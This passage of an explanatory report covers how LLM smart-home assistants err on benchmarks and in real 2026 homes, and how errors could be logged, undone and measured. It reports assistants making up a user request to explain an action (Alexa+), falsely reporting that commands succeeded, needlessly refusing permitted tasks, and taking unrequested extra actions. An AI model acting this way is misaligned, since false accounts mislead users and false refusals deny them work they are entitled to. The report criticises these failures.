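Querying the home made the largest difference for ambiguous requests. The paper attributes this to models using queries to fill in missing details and check the current settings. But the models can't have gained any new information about the home this way, because the single-attempt version already had all of it in its prompt. They may have used the information better when they retrieved it a little at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved most in medium-sized and large homes, where there is more to overlook. In medium-sized homes, which had about 35 devices, its score for ambiguous requests rose from 44.4% to 86.7%.

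The answer format probably contributed too. In the single-attempt version, the model had to label its answer as an action or a clarification question, and a wrong label counted as an error. In the version where the model queried the home, it replied in ordinary language. The paper's error breakdown lists many wrong labels for the single-attempt version and none for the other.

A score of 92% reflects how well the model asks questions and follows the replies, as well as how well it guesses. In one task, the user says "Use the oven to heat up my lunch" without giving a duration. The model should ask how long, receive the answer "five minutes" and set the oven to that time. It passes without guessing. For "The room is too dark", the stored answer sets two lights to 80% brightness and opens a curtain fully, a combination that a model would be unlikely to guess. Because the score isn't the share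 of guesses that were right, it can't be used as the probability *p* in Horvitz's rule, where *p* would have to exceed 0.88 in the earlier heating example.

Seo and colleagues come closer to measuring guesses, because they accept any device that moves the room's conditions in the right direction. In the 2026 version of their paper, they test 18 agents (models that can call tools over several steps) and find that the agents carry out explicit commands reliably and do worst on scheduling. If someone says "I'm cold" and the test expects the temperature to rise, stopping the fan would presumably still fail, because it makes the speaker feel warmer without warming the room.

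Assistants are more likely to make mistakes in homes with more devices. In *SMH-Bench*, when Gemini 3.1 Pro had the state of the whole home in its prompt, its score fell from 88.9% in the smallest homes, with five or six devices on average, to 76.8% in a home with 135. When it queried the home for this information instead, its score fell from 90.2% to 78.6%. The paper's text reports a fall from 95.3% to 83.8%, but its detailed results don't support this, and 95.3% is Gemini's score for single commands across all homes.

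Given the whole home state, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 96.0% of single commands right in small homes and 93.3% in the large one. For requests involving several devices, its accuracy dropped from 94.4% to 66.0%. One such request is to turn on fans only in rooms with humidity above 60%, which requires the model to pick out every device that qualifies and leave the others alone. "Make it cozy" would require a similar selection, but with no measurement like humidity to base it on.

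### Whether models know when to ask

In the single-attempt version of *SMH-Bench*, the number of wrong labels out of 1,100 tasks measures how well each model judged whether to act or ask.

| Model | Asked when it should have acted | Acted when it should have asked |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85 | 26 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 too often acted without asking, while GPT-5.4 too often asked unnecessary questions. Which is preferable depends on the weights used earlier, *e* for a wrong action and *k* for a question. Sonnet's errors of these two kinds total 14*k* + 46*e*, and GPT-5.4's total 60*k* + 25*e*. GPT-5.4 is therefore less annoying only if a wrong action is more than about 2.2 times as bad as a question. A wrong action is probably that bad if it heats an empty house, but not if it switches on a lamp.

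These models asked questions because the prompt told them to ask if a request had several reasonable interpretations and to act if it had only one. For models that query the home, the prompt also gave the example of a living room that is "a little hot" and has both a fan and an air conditioner. The prompt in MIST is stricter and tells the model never to guess.

Even under that instruction, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 93.3% of the cases in MIST where it should have asked a clarification question, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 10.6%. Flash-Lite also missed 94.0% of the cases where it should have said that a request was redundant. A smaller model may need separate software to decide when to ask, since the written instruction had so little effect. The cases were comparatively easy, because most ambiguities came from two devices or rooms with the same name or type. A program could find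 these duplicates by searching the device registry, but that search would not detect the ambiguity in "I'm cold."

In MIST, an assistant that did nothing would have left the home in the right final state in 71.62% of turns, because the right response was often a question, a rejection or a report. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79.53%, but the five open models scored between 48.76% and 60.94%, worse than doing nothing. At least 46% of the open models' wrong commands were unnecessary actions. The two larger Gemini models rarely made this mistake, and most often went wrong by choosing the wrong value, such as the wrong volume for a speaker.

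Some errors are also hard to detect by running the model again. Zhang and colleagues gave a Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion parameters the same requests three times, with some randomness in its answers. For HomeBench requests that involved several devices and could be carried out, 24.1% of outcomes changed between runs. In a comparable group of Home Assistant requests, only 4.5% changed, but 79.7% were wrong all three times. Software that estimates confidence by counting how often the model repeats an answer would get some warning of errors in the first group but might get very little in the second, although the three wrong answers may differ from one another.

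### Why rules for later are harder

No model in *SMH-Bench* got much more than 70% of standing automations right, partly because a model has to get both the trigger and the action right. If it got each right 84% of the time, independently, it would get both right about 71% of the time.

The model also has to write the trigger in a precise form. Times use a code with seven fields, from seconds to years, in which "every day at 10 p.m." becomes `0 0 22 * * ? *`. A sensor-based trigger must fire under exactly the same conditions as the one in the reference answer. In one task, a rule has to run when the kitchen has had no movement for fifteen minutes, so the model must find the right sensor and convert the delay to 900 seconds.

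Models sometimes interpreted a request for a rule correctly but didn't create the rule. One user wanted the stair and corridor lights to come on at half brightness whenever sensors detected someone. The model found that some areas seemed to lack a sensor, asked about this and stopped. Missing triggers account for 44 of GPT-5.4's roughly 200 classified errors when it queried the home, compared with 26 when it had the whole home state. This helps explain why its automation score fell from 65.3% with the whole home state to 49.3% with queries, although queries improved its answers to ambiguous requests. Querying required many steps before the model saved the rule, which gave it more opportunities to stop early.

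Seo and colleagues add cases in which the assistant must calculate when to act. If the kitchen light should go off when the dishwasher finishes, the assistant has to read the remaining time, work out when the cycle will end and schedule the light to turn off then. A harder request might require the dishwasher and the washing machine to finish together. The simulator confirms that it has saved the schedule but doesn't check whether the commands will work, and it reports no error if they later fail. The researchers designed it this way because devices in a real home can also change between scheduling and execution.

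GPT-5.1, which reasons at length before answering, did much better at scheduling but took three to five times as long. Neither other ways of organizing the agent's steps nor further training on successful attempts solved the problem. In *SMH-Bench*, turning off DeepSeek-V3.2's step-by-step reasoning lowered its overall score by 18.3 points when it had the whole home state and by 7.3 when it could query the home. A designer could use a slower model for new rules, which don't have to start immediately, and a faster one when someone asks for light.

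### Six ways an answer goes wrong

*SMH-Bench* sorts failures by the point at which they occurred, whereas the seven types in the Sasha study describe what people disliked about a plan.

| Error type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structured output | The answer lacks a part that the test needs | The model never creates the requested rule |
| Mode selection | The model asks instead of acting, or acts instead of asking | It picks one of two possible devices without asking |
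| Automation judging | The trigger is wrong, or the test can't evaluate it | A rule fires under different sensor readings from the reference |
| Action or tool validity | A command leaves out or misnames something the device requires | The model starts a water heater without a target temperature |
| Interaction efficiency | The model uses too many steps | It reaches the limit with only one light adjusted |
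| Format or runtime failure | The test can't read the answer | The JSON contains an error |

Many of these errors have little to do with interpreting what the speaker meant. In the water-heater case, the model found the right heater and the right operation but supplied only one of the three values the operation needs, so the user would get cold water. When Gemini 3.1 Pro queried the home, such missing or empty values made up 65 of its roughly 140 classified errors.

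DeepSeek-V3.2 was more likely to run out of steps, which accounted for 75 of its errors when it queried the home. In one task with a ten-step limit, a user wanted a reception room to feel warm and welcoming, with suitable lights, air conditioning and music. After finding four lights, the model used six steps to inspect individual devices, then adjusted one light and had no steps left for the music or the air conditioning. A higher limit might have let it finish, but the user would have waited longer.

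### What a smaller model loses first

Zhang and colleagues pruned four Qwen models, retrained each on about 50,000 smart-home examples and tested them on more than 19,500 requests. They scored four parts of each command separately. For "dim the bedroom light to 50", these are the operation (set), the device (bedroom light), the argument (brightness) and the value (50).

When the researchers pruned away half of a conventional model, accuracy fell by an average of 24.2 points for the device, 21.1 for the operation, 20.7 for the value and 14.5 for the argument. They suggest that operations and arguments come from a short list that recurs in every home, while devices and values depend on the particular home and request. A heavily pruned model may therefore still identify the right operation, such as dimming, but choose the wrong lamp or level. Most of the public test requests state the device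 and value explicitly, but vague commands often omit them. Pruning could reduce accuracy more on vague commands, though the study doesn't report results for them separately.

Pruning 10% of a conventional model lowered accuracy by less than 0.6 points in seven of the eight combinations of model and pruning method. The largest model has many specialized components, called experts, and uses only a few at a time. Removing 70% of its experts changed average accuracy by just 0.37 points.

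However, the average does not show how outcomes changed for individual requests. Across ten versions of that model, with 0% to 90% of the experts removed, 14.1% of outcomes on HomeBench switched between right and wrong at least once. If a company replaced its model with a cheaper one of equal accuracy, a command that a household regularly uses might stop working.

### The errors side by side

The percentages in this table measure different things, so a larger number in one row doesn't make that error more common than another.

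| Error | Example | How often it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Turning on the wrong oven | Second most common command error among open models in MIST |
| Wrong value | Setting the volume to 20 instead of 25 | Most common command error for the larger Gemini models in MIST |
| Unneeded extra action | Operating a device when the request needs only an answer | At least 46% of wrong commands by open models in MIST |
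| Invented device | Setting a storeroom air purifier that doesn't exist | One part of the 43% of GPT-4o's errors in HomeBench that involved overlooked information |
| Action where a question was due | Choosing between two bedrooms without asking | 25 to 46 of 1,100 tasks for four models in *SMH-Bench* |
| Needless question | Asking which light when only one fits | 14 to 85 of 1,100 tasks for the same four models |
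| Missed refusal | Carrying out a command for a function the device lacks | At most 12% of single impossible requests for o3-mini and 89% for Gemma 2 27B in HomeBench |
| Needless refusal | Rejecting a brightness change because the light is off | 7.7% of possible requests for the smallest unpruned Qwen3 model that Zhang and colleagues tested |

Some of these errors would be much easier for a household to notice than others. People hear a needless question immediately, but an extra action in another room may go unnoticed for hours. If an assistant invents a device, nothing happens unless the assistant redirects the command to a real one.

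### What the scores leave out

In all four tests, language models wrote or reworded the requests. GPT-3.5 did this for HomeBench, GPT-5 mini for SimuHome, GPT-5 for SMH-Bench and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for MIST. People checked the results with varying care. Two graduate students reviewed every request in SimuHome, while Li and colleagues sampled 10% of the requests for each home. Reviewers can confirm that a request sounds natural and fits its answer, but they can't tell whether people would say it at home, or how often.

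Training on a test's own examples may be less useful than it looks. Li and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters on their dataset, and it then beat GPT-4o on every type of request. It also did well with two kinds of device missing from its training examples. But GPT-3.5 generated both the training and test requests, so the model had already been trained on GPT-3.5's phrasing.

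Scoring against a single stored answer causes problems even for some explicit commands. One request in HomeBench lowers a media player's volume by "3 percent" from 28. The reference answer is 25, but someone who calculated 3% of 28 would choose 27. GPT-4o's answer of 20 was wrong on either reading, yet the scoring would mark 27 as equally wrong. The problem is much worse when the user states a goal instead of a command. In SMH-Bench, the stored answer to "I am going to rest for a while" is to play light music on one particular device, though many people would prefer silence.

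The reference answers also contain mistakes. Human raters checked 300 examples from MIST and judged the reference reply type correct in 92.33% of them, and the reference command correct in 92.91% of those that needed one. An assistant that always did the right thing might therefore lose seven or eight points, so small differences between high scores mean little.

Some tests use a model to judge answers from related models, which could bias the results. GPT-5 wrote the tasks in *SMH-Bench* and also judged some of the answers, including those from GPT-5.4. In MIST, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reworded the users' lines and classified the replies, and Gemini models scored highest. Neither fact proves a bias, and GPT-5's verdicts matched those of human experts in 98% of 200 sampled cases. But the experts checked whether GPT-5 had applied its rules correctly, and the rules are debatable. They reject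 clarification questions that are too broad, such as "What do you want to do?" They would probably also reject "What would help?", even though offering a list of options instead can leave out what the speaker wants.

MIST doesn't use real speakers. Its voices have American, British or Australian accents and speak at close to normal speed over steady artificial noise, with no television in the background and no two people talking at once. In the simulated homes, the model also always receives a correct list of devices and their current settings, which doesn't always happen in a real home.

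### A test that would settle the question

We still need to know what the speaker wanted, and only she can tell us. Researchers could install an assistant in a varied group of homes for a year, so that "I'm cold" comes up in July as well as January. For a random sample of vague commands, the assistant would record its best guess, its estimate of *p* and whether it would have asked a clarifying question. Before the assistant acted, the speaker would describe every outcome she would accept. If she would accept either turning up the heating or turning off the fan, both would count as correct.

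This test would show how often the assistant's best guess is acceptable. With 1,000 sampled commands and a 90% success rate, the margin of error would be about two percentage points, or somewhat more because many commands would come from the same people. The test would also show whether the assistant gives its weak guesses low probabilities. Of the guesses it rated 70% likely to be right, about 70% should be right. If only 50% were, Horvitz's rule would let the assistant act too often.

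Asking people what they want might change how they talk to the assistant, so the sample should be small enough that most commands aren't interrupted. In another random sample, the assistant could act immediately on half of the commands and ask first on the other half, and people could rate how much each response bothered them. Those ratings would let us replace the invented values of *e* and *k* with measured ones.

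Even a year might not produce enough evidence about how accurately an assistant handles unlocking requests. In the earlier example, the assistant had to be more than 99.4% sure before unlocking a door without asking. To show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 0.6%, researchers would need about 500 vague unlocking requests in a row without an error.

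## What goes wrong in real homes and how it is put right

A simulated home has no residents to notice a mistake and correct it. The case for acting at once assumes that real residents do so quickly, which would make a wrong guess cheap. Let *h* be the harm a wrong action does per hour, *T* the hours until someone reverses it, *r* the effort of reversing it, and *L* any loss that reversing it can't restore. The cost of the wrong action is then

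*e* = *hT* + *r* + *L*.

If a lamp comes on beside the person who gave the command, *T* is a few seconds and *L* is zero, so the person only has to say another sentence. In an empty room, an 8-watt bulb left on for ten hours uses about two cents' worth of electricity at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, while a 2-kilowatt heater uses six dollars' worth.

### Faults that users reported in 2026

In January 2026, an Alexa+ user wrote on Reddit that a light had come on without a request. According to Android Authority's *Alexa Plus attempts to gaslight user while turning the snark dial up*, the user asked why, and Alexa+ replied that the user had requested it. When the user pressed for evidence, Alexa+ said that the conversation history showed a request at 8:38 p.m. but that its routine logs did not.

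The story is based on one user's post, and the article includes no reply from Amazon. Android Authority concludes that Alexa+ made up the command, but the assistant may instead have picked up speech from a television or another resident. The missing log entry doesn't rule this out, because a log of routines might not include ordinary spoken commands.

The same month, another Reddit user asked Gemini for Home to play white noise. Android Authority's *You might need to argue with Gemini to get it to work* (2026) reports that the assistant said it could only broadcast messages, then played the noise after some encouragement. This case also comes from a single post. Google had told customers that Gemini for Home supports every action Google Assistant could perform.

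In March, a user posted that Gemini had refused to define a word because it could only translate. Google called the refusal a bug and said it was working on this and similar problems, according to Android Authority's *Google swears that fixes are on the way for these Home glitches* (2026). It advised users to say "stop" to get out of the loop. Google's reply confirms the fault but doesn't show how common it was.

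The reports from September come from more people. McNeal (2026), in *Wear OS users can't get Gemini to control their smart home*, describes complaints from dozens of people who gave Gemini commands through a smartwatch. Gemini replied that it had carried out the action, but nothing happened. The first person to post had the problem with lights, air conditioning, a vacuum cleaner and other devices. Gemini still worked through phones and smart speakers, and the Google Home app still worked on the watch, which suggests that the fault lay in the connection between Gemini on the watch and the home.

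Horne (2026) reports in *Gemini's rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto* that Google later said it had fixed the watch problem. By September 18, some drivers had a different problem. Gemini refused to turn on the air conditioning at home and said it couldn't control smart-home devices through Google Maps while the user was driving. The command had worked for months. Horne found no confirmed cause, so the refusal could have been a fault or a deliberate change that Google hadn't announced.

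### Four causes that can look alike

When someone says "turn on the light" and the room stays dark, they can't easily tell what went wrong. The assistant may have misinterpreted the request and turned on a light elsewhere, or it may have chosen the right light and failed to reach it. The two faults need different repairs.

Some misinterpretations come from device names. Thurrott's *Google Home Updated with Multiple Gemini Enhancements* describes a fix that lets a lamp called "Table Glow" respond to "turn on the lights", although its name doesn't contain the word "light". According to Droid Life, Google says Gemini has also become better at distinguishing a "lamp" from a "light". Once a household knows that a device's name is causing errors, it can avoid some of them by choosing a clearer name.

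When execution fails, the assistant has understood the command but the device doesn't carry it out, so better language understanding wouldn't help. For example, the link between Google and a device maker may have expired. In April, Google (2026) added a prompt to its app that identifies this cause and lets the user restore the link.

A false report is a separate fault because it can accompany either a success or a failure. The watch users' commands failed, but the assistant reported success. Without the false report, they would have known at once that they needed to use a phone or a switch. Someone who asks for the heating to go off, is told that it has, and then leaves the house has no reason to check. The false report increases *T*, even though it doesn't operate anything.

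Wrongly telling a user that the assistant can't do something usually does less damage, since the user knows the task isn't done. But it can teach people to stop asking for things the assistant can do. It may also weaken their trust in correct refusals, because a user who once got Gemini to play white noise by insisting has reason to argue the next time it refuses.

### How often speakers wake by mistake

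The measured rates of accidental activation predate the current LLM assistants. For *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues played 134 hours of television shows near popular smart speakers, in two rounds. In some cases, a speaker activated falsely 0.95 times per hour. At that rate, a television on for four hours a day would wake a speaker almost four times daily.

Most of these activations would probably not operate a device, because the words that follow must also resemble a command. Most television dialogue would not match an older assistant's narrow set of templates. A language model can interpret a remark such as "it's freezing in here" as a request, so the same false activation might now be more likely to operate a device. Only new tests of Alexa+ and Gemini for Home could show whether this is true.

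A speaker in the wrong room can also respond to a genuine wake word. In Android Authority's *Months after the promised change, Google Home is as unreliable as it* (2026), a writer describes standing in front of her kitchen display while speakers in her upstairs office tried to answer. On another occasion, she woke the assistant, hesitated and said "nothing", and it gave her a long explanation of the phone company Nothing.

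Some assistants keep listening after a reply so that the user can continue without repeating the wake word. This makes corrections easier, but it also lets the assistant hear remarks meant for somebody else. Google said in April 2026 that Gemini could use context to ignore irrelevant speech, and in June that it had become better at ignoring background speech, but gave no error rate in either announcement.

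### Why simple commands can become less steady

People often complain that the new assistants fail at things the old ones did every day. The Verge's *How AI broke the smart home in 2025* (2025) reports that after its writer switched to Alexa+, the assistant stopped reliably running her coffee routine and gave a different explanation almost every time. Yet when told "I want it dimmer in here and warmer", it could adjust both the lights and the thermostat.

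Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told The Verge that the older assistants were "template matchers", which looked for a keyword and then expected one to three more words. An LLM's output is partly random, so the same command can produce a different response the next day.

Riedl points to a second source of error. To operate a device, the LLM has to write a function call, which is an instruction to another program in an exact format. It can correctly infer that someone wants coffee and still get the format wrong.

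People easily notice a small loss of reliability in a command they use daily. If a morning routine works 98% of the time and failures are independent, it has about a 45% chance of failing at least once in 30 days. A template that doesn't recognize a phrase will fail every time, but the owner can learn a phrase that works and keep using it. An LLM may occasionally fail even on a phrase that usually works.

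Designers can reduce the randomness, but Riedl says this also makes an assistant less conversational. Even a model that always picks its most probable answer may respond differently when the conversation or home state in its prompt changes. Another solution is to send exact commands to a template matcher first, as Home Assistant can. In late 2025, Google used a tightly constrained system for its speakers and kept the more conversational Gemini Live separate, but eventually wanted Gemini Live to run everything.

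The older assistants had problems too. A Consumer Reports reviewer found the old Alexa increasingly buggy and had begun moving his home away from it before Alexa+ arrived. Gizmodo notes that users made the same complaints about speed and accuracy before companies added generative AI. The Android Authority writer with the upstairs speakers had Gemini's new voice but still got Google Assistant's answers because she uses English in France. Her complaint that "turn off all the lights" leaves one or two on therefore applies to the older system.

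Dhruv Jain, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told The Verge that his research had also found the newer assistants less reliable. He doesn't expect them to become as accurate on fixed commands as the old technology, and sees a trade-off between accuracy and a wider range of abilities. Riedl's explanation makes the loss of reliability plausible, but measuring it would require testing both generations on the same commands in the same homes.

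### What Google changed by November

Google's updates show which faults it considered common enough to fix. In March, it said that routines would start more reliably and that Gemini would cut people off less often, according to 9to5Google. On May 27, Google reported fewer cases where Gemini wrongly responded that it couldn't play music or control lights. It also promised more consistent responses to requests such as making the living room "a little warmer".

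The August update covered light controls, among other things, but TechRadar's *A new Gemini for Home update is rolling out, but users are* reports that users criticized Google for leaving other features broken. In September, Gemini became able to combine media and device commands. *Gemini for Home just fixed one of its strangest limitations* (Oberoi, 2026) explains that a request like "Turn off the lights and stop the music" could previously lead to a confused reply or an error. Android Central's *Gemini acting funny?* (2026) reports on another large patch at the end of October.

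The second November update fixed a fault that affected corrections. Gemini sometimes lost the context when a user asked it to turn the living-room lights back on shortly after turning them off. *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and fixes for follow-up* (Keverenge, 2026) also describes a fix for Gemini wrongly saying that nothing was playing when a user asked it to stop the music. Keverenge mentions that some users had begun to like the assistant more, particularly because it had become faster.

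Because of these fixes, a complaint about Gemini from January may no longer apply in November. But a fix for one way of controlling a device may not help with another. Google acknowledged false refusals in March and reported fewer of them in May, yet drivers encountered a new kind in September.

### Noticing and correcting a mistake

Recovering from a mistake starts with the assistant saying what it did. If it says "I've set the living-room thermostat to 23 °C", the user can tell whether it chose the wrong device or temperature, which "Okay" would not reveal. A spoken report is unnecessary when the user can see the result, such as a lamp turning on in the same room, but it is needed for an action in another room, where there may be nobody to see it.

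The assistant should tell the user what the device did rather than what it was told to do. Ordinary software can send the command, wait briefly, read the device's state and compare it with the requested one. If they differ, the assistant can say, for example, that the light didn't respond. This check could have prevented the false report in the watch fault, provided it reached the devices. A thermostat may still confirm its new target when the boiler is broken, so the assistant should say that it has changed the target, not that the room is getting warmer.

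Undo works best if the software saves the earlier state before acting, because the opposite operation doesn't always restore it. If the assistant raised a lamp from 40% to 100%, "turn off the lamp" would switch it off, while undo would return it to 40%. A request such as "make it cozy" may change four devices, and one "undo" should restore all of them. But if someone has since adjusted the heater by hand, undo should leave the heater alone, because the new setting was a deliberate choice.

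A log helps when nobody notices straight away. For "I'm cold", it could keep what the speaker said separate from what the assistant inferred.

| Part of the log | Example |
|---|---|
| What started it | Wake word at the living-room speaker, 19:42 |
| Words heard | "I'm cold" |
| Inference | The speaker wants a warmer room |
| Command sent | Set the thermostat to 23 °C |
| State before | 21 °C target |
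| State read back | 23 °C target |

If the log recorded only "user asked for more heating", it would present the assistant's guess as the user's request. Ordinary software should write each entry as the event happens, because a language model that has to explain an action afterwards may make up a plausible story, which may be what happened in the Alexa+ exchange. With a log like this, the user could have checked whether a microphone had picked up anything at 8:38 and, if so, which words. The Android Authority writer found no logs or explanations in Google Home when commands failed and spent time blaming her internet connection and language settings.

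Correcting by voice is convenient, but it relies on the assistant that made the mistake. "No, the other one" is itself a vague command, and the assistant can interpret it only if it remembers the last action. If each correction works 80% of the time, one in 25 mistakes will remain after two attempts. A fixed phrase such as "undo that", handled without the language model, would be more dependable. People also need a switch, a dial or an app that still works when voice commands fail. The same writer says that she and her husband repeat a failed command and then reach for their phones.

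Correction is harder when a command should take effect later. BGR's *4 Of The Weirdest Alexa Habits Users Have Encountered*, from June 2026, recounts a Reddit user's attempts to have a light turn off after ten minutes. Alexa+ repeatedly created a one-time routine and confirmed it immediately, but the light stayed on. The user could discover the failure only after the ten minutes had passed. A useful log would therefore record whether a routine ran as well as when the assistant saved it.

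### What undo can repair

How much undo can repair often depends on how soon someone uses it.

| Wrong action | Reversed within seconds | Reversed after an hour or more |
|---|---|---|
| A lamp comes on in an occupied room | Nothing lasting | A little electricity, and perhaps lost sleep |
| The heating goes up | Almost nothing | The room takes time to cool, and the energy is gone |
| The assistant deletes a stored rule | Nothing, if it kept a copy | The rule returns, but not the runs it missed |
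| A message plays on every speaker | People have already heard it | The same |
| The garage door opens | Probably nothing | Someone may have come in or taken something |

The assumption behind acting at once holds well for the lamp but fails for a door left open for an hour. A log can show how long the door was open and a camera may show who entered, but neither undoes a theft. The earlier rules for locks exist because *L* can be large even when *r* is only one sentence.

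Speed matters most for actions between these extremes. An alert that reduces *T* from ten hours to one cuts the cost of electricity wasted by the 2-kilowatt heater from six dollars to 60 cents. The alert has to reach someone who can act on it, so a spoken announcement in an empty house would save nothing.

### Complaints without a denominator

All the complaints described here came from people who had noticed a fault, so they don't show how many wrong actions went unnoticed. That is the figure most needed to judge whether mistakes do little harm. The total number of commands or users is also missing, so the complaints can't be turned into a rate. Forty complaints would be alarming if 400 people used the feature, but much less so if 400,000 did.

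Readers' polls provide numbers but don't solve this problem, because people choose whether to vote. Someone whose lights work has less reason to read an article about unreliable lights, and more votes don't correct for that. In Horne's poll about Gemini in cars, 29% of 598 votes were for calling it too chatty and unreliable, but 20% came from people who hadn't tried it. In a July 2025 Android Authority poll about Google Home, which received more than 10,000 votes, seven in ten reported frequent problems. That poll took place before Gemini for Home arrived, so it isn't evidence against the newer assistant.

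Reviewers' tests involve a known but small number of attempts. In March, a New York Times columnist set up bulbs and sensors with Alexa+ and found that some features didn't work. The Indian Express ran the column as *The smart home never quite worked. Now it’s getting an AI reboot*. A test in one home with new accessories can reveal a fault, but not how many homes have it.

The companies could provide better figures, but they publish few error rates. Google describes improvements with phrases such as "significantly reduced" without giving the rate before or after. Han and colleagues' 2.59% correction rate for MiCU is unusual because it gives corrections as a share of a total.

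PCQuest's *When smart homes become another IT job* proposes dividing the number of automated operations that succeed unattended by the number attempted. The result depends on how a company defines success. If the company counted every "done" from the assistant as a success, the watch fault would have looked like perfect performance. Success should mean that the device reached the requested state and that a resident wanted it to.

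Google already collects some of the data such a measure needs. Since May 2026, it has shown thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on its smart displays after most voice interactions, and it gives device makers a page to monitor connection errors. The ratings would still miss errors that nobody notices, such as a heater running in another room.

A company could find errors that residents didn't correct by taking a random sample of actions and asking residents the same evening whether they had wanted each one. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 actions were unwanted and residents had reversed 30 of them. The error rate would be 5%, but counting only corrections would have given 3%.

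The company should publish these figures separately for lamps, heating, doors and stored rules, along with how long residents took to make each reversal. It should also report how often the assistant's spoken reply did not match the device's actual state, how many false activations occurred per speaker per day, and how many of those operated something. Acting at once would do little harm with a given kind of device if residents reversed nearly every unwanted action within a minute, but it would do more if, for example, many heaters ran until morning.
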